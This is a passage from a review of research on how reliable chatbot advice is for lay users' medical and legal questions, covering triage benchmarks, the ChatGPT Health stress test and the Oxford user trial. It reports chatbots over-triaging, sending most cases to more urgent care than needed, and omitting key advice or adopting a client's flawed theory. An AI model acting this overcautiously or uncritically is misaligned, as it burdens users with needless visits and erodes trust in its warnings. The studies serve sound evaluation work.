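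Repetition is more useful when the problem is an incomplete answer. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find studies on 20 medical questions, and compared the results with expert reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. On average, a single response found 39 per cent of the studies in the matching review. All 36 responses to each question, from three chatbots and with the user described in three different ways, together found 74 per cent. Asking again can therefore turn up something the first answer left out, but about a quarter of the studies appeared in none of the responses, and patients are unlikely to ask 36 times.

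### Repeating and rewording health questions

Current chatbots answer general health questions fairly consistently. In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) asked three chatbots 79 common questions five times each. The two surgeons judged that all five answers would leave a patient with the same understanding for 96.2 per cent of the questions with ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and for 88.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap that may be due to chance. However, they excluded questions that depended on an individual patient's circumstances, and the student's question does depend on them.

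Five repetitions are also too few to find rare failures. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* recommends that researchers repeat high-risk questions at least three to five times per model. That is better than the single attempt in many audits, but if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer one time in fifty, five attempts will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

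Rewording a question is a somewhat stronger test than repeating it, because some wrong answers depend on the phrasing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 mostly older models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings with the same meaning. They turned off random sampling, so any change had to come from the wording. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but in the worst case 23 per cent of the questions switched between right and wrong. The stable average doesn't help a user who asks only once, in his own words.

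In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a question changes what AI models conclude about medical treatments. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, summaries of the relevant clinical trials and asked matched pairs of questions, such as how effective or how *ineffective* a treatment was. A separate model judged which conclusion each answer reached. The conclusions matched 76.2 per cent of the time when the researchers asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0 per cent of the time when they asked one positive and one negative question. The wording therefore had an effect, but most of the disagreement occurred without any change of wording. Some of the disagreement may reflect fine distinctions, since the judging model had to count "no difference" and "uncertain" as different conclusions.

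Wording had a larger effect in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, for example by mentioning a friend's experience and then announcing a decision. In these conversations, the match rate was 78.4 per cent between two positive conversations and 70.7 per cent between a positive and a negative one. Someone who wants to test an answer would therefore do better to start a new conversation than to argue in the old one. Both studies reworded questions without changing the facts, whereas real users also change the facts they mention, as the two people who received opposite headache advice did.

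*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) provides the clearest case of consistent but dangerous advice. Harada gave GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, scenarios in Japanese about invented people with various symptoms, and had it choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. Six of the scenarios contained red flags, including a sudden severe headache that got worse with movement. Harada ran them with ordinary random sampling and again with a setting that makes the model almost always pick the most probable word.

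The second setting made the model far more consistent but no safer. In the red-flag cases, agreement between runs rose from 0.44 to 0.91 with one style of prompt and from 0.46 to 0.93 with another. The model's main recommendation was not urgent enough in 99.7 to 100 per cent of the red-flag answers, whichever setting Harada used. For the sudden headache, it usually recommended self-care under the second setting. Someone who repeated the question to be safe would have received the same bad advice and become more confident in it.

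Harada's figures are weak evidence of how often current chatbots under-triage. The model was small and already old, and Harada set the acceptable actions from published guidance without having clinicians review each case. More importantly, the prompt told the model to behave as a layperson and to avoid medical advice, so it may partly have been imitating an ordinary person. The result about consistency doesn't depend on any of this, because both settings used the same instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models (2026)* found a similar pattern in medical exam questions, where the most consistent model, Gemma 2, was also the least accurate.

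### Asking a different chatbot

As Goldman's argument implies, a second chatbot from another company is a better check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the overlap with a standard formula. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another accepts a share p₂, the share that both accept is

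$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the two models accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims. With independent errors, both accept only 0.5 per cent, and the weaker model exposes nine tenths of the better one's mistakes. In the worst case, both accept 5 per cent and the weaker model exposes none of them.

Across 15 models whose weights anyone can download, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would raise the share of exposed mistakes from about 43 to 56 per cent. In their tests, however, the benefit nearly disappeared. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.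 Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two came from different families.

Other studies find a large overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Some overlap is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, to people as well as models. But the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

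The same thing happens in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web search. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, though the comparison is a little unfair to voting because the vote included some weak models. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a lay user who consulted all 15 would have had no way of knowing which one to follow.

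Some evidence also favours second opinions. *LLMs as a Jury (2026)* argues that combining answers from different models can be more accurate than combining repeated answers from one equally accurate model, because different models are less likely to give the same wrong answer. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help? (2026)* shows that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed on questions that all of them get wrong. Such questions were almost absent from its multiple-choice tests but appeared when the models had to write their own answers, as they usually do in chatbots.

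Users can also look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite separately, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which a person can see without knowing the subject. The student could ask in one conversation whether it is safe to wait until morning and in another whether waiting is dangerous. In the models' written answers, this method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on the test. It cannot expose errors that are consistent, as when a model wrongly says in one conversation that waiting is safe and in the other that it is not dangerous.

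Outside information helped far more than adding models. When Wind and colleagues put models in panels of three without reference material, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9 per cent of the radiology questions. Giving each of the 34 models a short explanation by a clinician raised average accuracy from 73.5 to 94.1 per cent and cut high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 per cent. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is the most that good information could achieve. Text retrieved automatically from a radiology reference site reduced high-risk errors only to 9.6 per cent.

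## Tests of chatbot answers without human users

The rule for when to check an answer depends on p, the chance that the answer is wrong. Researchers estimate p by giving cases directly to the models and grading the replies. Most researchers use vignettes, which are written descriptions that stand in for real patients or clients, and compare each reply with an answer that experts have approved. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with its own scoring rules, which researchers use to compare models on the same questions and find the kinds of cases that models get wrong.

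### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered the details to protect the patients. They kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended answer. The specialists also picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, which gave another 1,000 versions.

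Each of the 100 cases has a long list of actions a doctor might take. Eight language models suggested good and bad options, which physicians merged and checked, leaving 4,249 across all the cases. Three physicians then rated every option from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a doctor should take the action and 3 or less means she should not. Leaving out a needed action is an error of omission, and recommending a harmful one is an error of commission. Errors are more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale, so omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could do severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the action at that level.

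In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of her cancer drug. Her next dose was due in two weeks and she wanted to continue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective medicines. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

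The overall score gives severe errors a weight of 24, moderate errors 8 and mild errors 1. Suppose a case has three needed actions, and omitting them would be a severe, a moderate and a mild error respectively. An answer that omits only the first covers 9/33 of the weighted total, or 27 per cent, while an answer that omits the other two covers 73 per cent.

The 2026 version of the paper reports on 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools. Depending on the system, the advice could have done severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Doing nothing for the patient could have done severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, so even the worst model did better than inaction, but its rate was only a third lower. The clinical tools, which search medical articles and guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates, so the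 rate for a general chatbot on a lay user's phone is probably higher than 2.9 per cent. Every model also did worse on the altered versions, although the right advice had not changed.

These percentages don't measure how often patients are injured. The cases were hard enough that a doctor had consulted a specialist, and the scores assume that someone follows the advice exactly and does nothing else. The grading program also often counted a step as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it.

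Many of the omissions in the chatbots' answers concerned counselling and follow-up, such as telling a patient which symptoms mean she should come back. A doctor would fill in that advice without thinking, but lay users might not, even though it may be the most important part of the answer for them. The benchmark may therefore overstate the danger of omissions for doctors, its intended readers, and understate it for lay users.

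*IatroBench* (2026) used different cases and scored each kind of harm separately, and it found the same imbalance. Its six models averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for harm from omission and no more than 0.61 for harm from commission. Anthropic's Opus scored the answers and was also one of the six models, with the lowest omission score, so the ranking is less reliable than the general pattern.

An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), gives examples of errors from a test of four chatbots. Some answers left out emergency precautions about miscarriage, and some recommended that infants drink water.

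### The stress test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether it could identify how urgently a patient needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

One study used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests. The study tested each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might sway the judgement, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses.

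The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The chatbot was also told to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had set the correct levels from clinical guidelines, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

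Newspapers and medical magazines widely repeated the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of the emergencies. The figure comes from 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, two describing a severe asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the asthma vignettes, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four doses from a rescue inhaler. In the version with measurements, low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide suggested that breathing might soon fail. ChatGPT Health usually recognised that something was wrong, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and chose the less urgent option C.

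Later that month the team tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness will progress. Adding these responses to the first 64 gives 33 errors in 192, or 17 per cent, so the headline figure depends heavily on the choice of cases.

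The chatbot also over-triaged minor problems, meaning that it recommended more urgent care than they needed. When a patient could safely have stayed at home, it recommended a doctor or the emergency department in 65 per cent of responses, and in 95 per cent when the vignette contained no measurements.

Other results are harder to explain by the choice of emergencies. In borderline cases, the remark meant to sway the judgement raised the share of shifted answers from 3 to 13 per cent. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 responses when the case description left out test results, and in none of the 16 when it included them. Its stated confidence averaged 79 per cent when it was right and 76 per cent when it was wrong, so a user could not have relied on it to spot the errors.

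In the referees' reports published with the paper, one referee pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that 16 near-identical versions of a vignette are not 16 separate tests if the variations barely affect the answer. The same referee thought that real patients would not write such prompts or ask for a single-letter answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes the results reproducible. They also argued that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with real people's incomplete messages. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continually updates the model.

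### How the answer format changed the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much of the failure came from the prompt. In their first experiment, they used their own asthma case and had each of five models answer it 25 times by choosing one of four letters and 25 times in free text. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time in free text. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The team also tested the ban on questions and the other restrictions separately, and none had a comparable effect.

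The first version of the paper, in March 2026, concluded that natural conversation fixes triage errors. The team has since withdrawn that general claim because a closer replication gave a different result. In the replication, they gave six models the 60 original vignettes in four formats, using the version with a white man and no added remarks. A clinician checked that the rewrites in a patient's voice kept all the facts. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes that produced the 52 per cent figure.

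| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers at an accepted level | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text made the models look worse. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers by translating each one into a letter. Whenever they placed an answer to an emergency below D, they chose C. When the message described ketoacidosis without measurements, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for "today", so the graders chose C. But when the models had to answer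 the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

Across all 60 vignettes, 60 per cent of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know. This is reasonable as a first reply, and a doctor on the phone might do the same, but it leaves part of the triage to the patient. Someone with diabetes and a glucose meter at home can act on such advice. The student with the headache could act on "go to hospital if the pain came on suddenly" if he reads that far and remembers how the pain began.

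The 52 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and much of it depends on whether the asthma cases should have counted as emergencies. The clinician who audited the replication didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If answer C had been acceptable for asthma, only the ketoacidosis vignettes would have remained as emergencies, with 5 errors in 32 responses, or 16 per cent.

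The format doesn't explain everything, though. On the asthma case with measurements, all six models in the replication chose D on both attempts with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health had chosen C for the same text, and for 13 of the case's 16 versions in all. This is good evidence of a weakness in the product in January 2026, but only for one kind of case. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most of those in the replication.

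Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, so their results don't show that it is safe either. They also collected a new answer for each format, so a difference between two rows of the table may reflect a change in the advice, the grading or both.

### Missed emergencies and excess caution

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) distinguished between answers that overstated urgency and answers that understated it, which a single accuracy figure would combine. They used 112 psychiatric vignettes covering problems such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal, divided equally among four levels of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment. One language model wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist screened them, and another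 model turned them into messages from the patient or a relative.

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent (uncertainty range about 2 to 16 per cent). In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In their explanations, they often acknowledged that the person was deteriorating badly, but gave weight to the absence of active suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health had reasoned similarly about the asthma patient who could still speak.

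Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Among cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level for only 20 per cent and rated the other 80 per cent as more urgent than they were. Results were much the same when the chatbots answered in a free-text sentence, so the answer format mattered less here than in the dispute over ChatGPT Health.

A chatbot can miss few emergencies by treating most cases as urgent. One that sent everybody for immediate assessment would miss none and would still be right on a quarter of these vignettes. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to be the most overcautious. But the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order, and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted these thresholds for each chatbot, accuracy rose without more missed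 emergencies, at least on reworded versions of the same cases.

For a lay user, a chatbot that is too cautious usually does less harm than one that is not cautious enough. But an unnecessary hospital visit still costs money and can mean a night in a waiting room, and a user who has made two such visits on a chatbot's advice may ignore its third warning.

### Mistakes that the user brings along

People also ask questions that contain a mistake. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts rated the answers. HealthDay (2026) reports that the researchers found 30 per cent of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic.

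The team designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, so the test shows how the chatbots coped with leading questions on disputed subjects. Some people certainly ask such questions, but headlines such as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* wrongly made the result sound like an everyday error rate. The chatbots did better on closed questions than on open ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

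The audit is also weak evidence about the chatbots people use now, because the ones it tested were old. The team ran the test in February 2025 and published the results in April 2026, and PsyPost lists the version of ChatGPT as 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in more depth, using legal disputes and newer models. For this benchmark, 25 legal experts took 461 disputes from Chinese and American court opinions and wrote down each fact twice, once as the client believes it and once as the court found it. A language model plays the client and is given only the client's version. The model under test plays the lawyer, asks questions for up to ten turns and then writes a memo on the case. A panel of models grades the memo against the experts' checklists. When legal experts graded a sample, they agreed with the panel on 95.5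 per cent of the items.

GPT-5.5 did best of 26 models. It covered 84 per cent of the facts, and the conversation supported 93 per cent of the claims in its memos. But it asked only 58 per cent of the questions the experts considered necessary, and its legal reasoning scored 0.562 out of 1.

One dispute about performance pay shows how a model can do well on some of those figures and badly on others. The client was convinced that his employer had underpaid him. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions, covered 95 per cent of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it built the whole case on the client's theory. It didn't first check whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus, whether the entry on the pay slip was a commitment to pay, or whether a related company that employed him later was legally a separate employer. It scored 0.1 for its handling of the facts and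 zero on the legal issues.

The client would probably have been delighted with this memo, which accurately summarized his story and added the law that seemed to support him. As with the dark-room advice, checking the memo's facts would have revealed no errors.

In another dispute, the simulated client gave short, evasive answers about a photograph and a report published online. The model Kimi K2.6 treated the open questions as settled in the client's favour. Models generally did worse with clients who said little or left everything to the lawyer than with cooperative ones. Their performance fell much less with clients who argued back. This is a problem for lay users, who often say too little.

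Real clients may behave differently from simulated ones, and the models could not look anything up or read the client's documents. All the disputes had reached a court, so they were probably harder than most questions people ask about a deposit or a parking fine.

### Limits of the answer keys and the cases

Most test cases are far tidier than real messages. In the psychiatric test, the typical message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed to judge the urgency, unlike many of the opening messages that Bean and colleagues read. Missing information seems to lower accuracy. On the vignettes with a single accepted level, ChatGPT Health chose that level in 78 per cent of responses when it was given measurements and 55 per cent when it was not. Across all 60 vignettes, the six models in the replication scored 85 per cent with measurements and 73 per cent without them in free text.

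Ramaswamy and colleagues may therefore be right that real use is harder. But in real use a chatbot can ask for missing information, which their prompt did not allow. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it is graded. Such a test would still not include the person who has to act on the advice, and people with a chatbot often do worse than the chatbot alone. When Wu and colleagues gave doctors access to GPT-5.4, the doctors left out many of its good recommendations.

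The answer keys are also less reliable than they appear. Two clinicians who read the same psychiatric vignette chose the same level 63 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about the middle levels, where the chatbots also did worst, so some of the chatbots' errors are on cases where doctors would also have disagreed. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health test, the clinician reviewed 15 contested answers and made a choice within the accepted range for only 6 of them. The physicians who rated the options in NOHARM agreed much more closely. Their ratings fell within three neighbouring points on the nine-point scale for 95.5 per cent of the clearly good or bad options. But most of the specialists came from academic hospitals, where practice may differ from that in a village surgery.

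Finally, the models change faster than researchers can publish. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed trials in August 2026, less than five months after their main test, two of the 15 chatbots were no longer available through the service the team had used. Newer versions are not always better at triage. The team compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and fell by 5 for Claude Sonnet, while changes in recognising emergencies were small and went in both directions.

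## Experiments in which lay people decide with a chatbot's help

To learn whether a chatbot helps people decide, researchers have to give people a problem and grade what they choose to do. Few teams have done this. The best-known trial, by Bean and colleagues, included the student with the headache.

### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, recruited their 1,298 participants between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly divided them into four groups, each with a mix of people similar to the UK's adult population. Three groups had to consult a chatbot at least once about each case. One used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth group was the control and could use whatever they would normally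 use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

Each participant worked through up to two of the ten cases, and the team stopped collecting answers when every group had given 600. The cases ranged from a common cold to pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Each was written in the second person and mixed the important symptoms with details about daily life, diet and past illnesses, so participants had to work out what mattered. They then said which of five levels of care they needed and which medical conditions had led them to choose it.

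Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each case. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the conditions worth considering. An answer counted as right if it contained any condition on their list. The team also gave each model the full text of every case 60 times, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in chats with participants | Chose the right level of care when alone |
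|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

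The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, this would mean about 47 per cent of the control group's were. The control group also named more of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. There was no reliable difference between the control group and any of the chatbot groups in choosing a level of care, but with 600 answers per group the trial could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

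The drop from 95 per cent to a third is the trial's most striking result, but it slightly overstates how badly the participants did. Every extra condition listed is another chance of a match, so the scoring rule favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

Naming the condition also matters less than choosing the right level of care. The student doesn't need to know the word "haemorrhage" as long as he goes to hospital. Most of the errors about the level of care began with the models, which chose wrongly 44 per cent of the time even when given the whole case. A participant who followed a model's advice exactly would often have sought the wrong care. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, suggests that this is because models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports,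 and get much less of the practical judgement that doctors acquire through experience.

### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when tested alone, but mentioned one in only about 69 per cent of their chats with participants. Participants included one in their final answers about a third of the time overall. Roughly 26 percentage points of the drop therefore came from chats in which the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and another 35 from chats in which it did but the participant left it out.

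The first loss came partly from what people typed. In nine of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the user left out relevant information at first and never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant whose case described gallstones told the chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and got answers about stress.

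The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, the chatbot focused on a single term, in one case "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. Another chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

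The second loss occurred when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions, and it is harder to attribute to what they typed. On average, a chatbot mentioned 2.21 conditions in a conversation, and only 34 per cent of them were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants finally wrote down, 38.7 per cent were on it. Someone who picked blindly from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34 per cent of the time, so the participants' own judgement added very little. They saw the right answer next to one or two wrong ones and couldn't tell them apart, as one would expect of people who don't know medicine.

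Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. The differences between models are small and may be partly due to chance, but they do not suggest that a chatbot helps its users more just by mentioning a relevant condition more often.

Some participants coped well. One seems to have deliberately withheld a symptom and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others redirected a conversation after the chatbot had gone wrong. Bean and colleagues don't report how common such behaviour was in the other conversations.

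### Two descriptions of one headache

The Star printed the messages behind the contrasting headache advice. GPT-4o told the person it sent to a dark room that they might have a migraine or tension headache and should see a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

The person GPT-4o told to go to hospital had described the worst headache ever and mentioned twice that it started suddenly. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a bleed in the brain.

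Andrew Bean said of the two messages that "very, very small words make very big differences". These words seem minor to a lay person, but doctors listen for them, so GPT-4o was right to take the second message more seriously. Its mistake with the first was to offer a common explanation without asking how the pain began. Its advice to seek help if things got worse also gave little protection, because the pain of a bleed can peak almost at once, and someone waiting for it to get worse may wait too long.

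Both participants had started from the same written case. One of them read about the sudden onset and still left it out, presumably because it didn't seem important.

### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Developers often cite a model's score on medical licensing questions as evidence that it can help patients. To test this, Bean and colleagues gave the same three models 236 such questions about the conditions in their ten cases. The models usually scored above 60 per cent, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate, but their scores had almost no relation to how well participants did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases a model scored more than 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users gave the right answer.

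Exam questions lack the difficulties that caused trouble in the trial. A doctor has already chosen the relevant facts and written them in medical language, and the model only has to pick one of a few options. It doesn't have to find out what the patient forgot to mention or help a frightened person understand which of three possibilities matters.

Simulated patients seem closer to real use, but they did much better than the human participants. The team gave GPT-4o a case and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and get help from one of the chatbots. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time.

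Simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which cases people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one case than on another, people scored only two or three points higher for the level of care and no higher for naming conditions.

Part of the reason is probably that a model can't set aside its medical knowledge when told to. A simulated patient who has read about a sudden headache tends to mention that it was sudden, because the model has learned from thousands of texts in which the two go together. Simulated patients also vary far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The simulated clients in the legal benchmark DLawBench may share this weakness, although they follow a script that contains their misunderstandings.

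### A trial in which a symptom checker helped

The Oxford participants had to describe the problem and then use the reply. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested only the second step, so the researchers typed in the symptoms. In March 2024 they gave each of 600 people in Germany, none with professional medical training, one of 27 cases. Real patients had written the descriptions while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between treating the problem at home, seeing a doctor and going straight to emergency care. They chose again after reading advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker (a program built to collect symptoms and suggest possible causes and a level of care).

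The share of right choices rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent among people who read Ada's advice, but barely changed among those who read ChatGPT's, going from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent.

The average for ChatGPT combines two opposite changes. After reading its advice, people recognised 90.9 per cent of the emergencies, up from 68.2, although the trial contained so few emergencies that this may be chance. But when a problem needed no doctor, the share who correctly chose to stay at home fell from 16.3 to 8.1 per cent. With Ada, that share rose from 13.1 to 36.9 per cent, which accounts for most of Ada's advantage. ChatGPT therefore did influence people, mainly by making them more cautious, though most had already been too cautious about the problems that needed no doctor.

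Kopka and colleagues also watched and interviewed 24 other people as they used one of the two programs. Some found the amount of information overwhelming or read advice that contradicted their own view, so they decided to see a doctor. Others accepted a recommendation because it matched a past experience. That is sensible with a cold, but it could lead someone who has had migraines to accept "migraine" as the explanation for a headache caused by a brain bleed.

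The team chose Ada because it had been among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, so other symptom checkers may not help in the same way. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers chose the right level of care in 11.5 to 90.0 per cent of cases. Language models did so in 57.8 to 76.0 per cent, and lay people on their own in 47.3 to 62.4 per cent. Even Ada might help less at home, where people enter their own symptoms. In the trial, three members of the team entered the symptoms separately and used the majority result.

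### Facts that lay people leave out of legal questions

Lay people also leave out important facts when they ask about the law. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with 16 Chinese undergraduates, eight studying law and eight with no legal background. The students read about real civil cases, spending two minutes on each. Then, without the text, each student wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the person suing, describing the case in detail and asking whether the claim would succeed.

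The researchers used 50 cases whose outcomes had each depended on two disputed points, and two legal experts had marked the most important fact for each point. The law students included 86.6 per cent of these facts in their messages, while the lay students included 68.1 per cent, although their messages were nearly as long. Of the lay students' messages, 44 per cent lacked at least one of the two facts, compared with 21 per cent of the law students'.

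One of the incomplete messages came from a case about a farmer and his neighbour. Her sheep had eaten his crops, he had taken one of her sheep in return, and the police had got them both to sign a settlement. She then took 500 bundles of cornstalks from his field. The message was a question about whether he could sue for their value, but it left out the terms of the settlement, which might have given her the cornstalks. The model Kimi K2.5 replied that he could "absolutely sue" and told him which papers to take to court.

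When the researchers gave GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 the incomplete messages, the models predicted the outcome outright in 34 to 41 per cent of their replies and plainly stated that information was missing in only 4 to 7 per cent. In roughly another 30 per cent, they explained how the answer would depend on the missing facts, which gives the reader a chance to notice the gap.

The study tests memory as well as judgement. Law students may remember legal facts better, as chess players remember positions, whereas a real client has lived through the dispute and can look up the settlement. But a real client also has to choose from months of events instead of a page, and has strong feelings about some of them. With only eight people in each group, one or two careless writers could also shift the averages. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction matches what happened in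 the Oxford conversations. The tenant with the 21-day limit also didn't think the date on the court's decision was worth mentioning.

### Trials without published results

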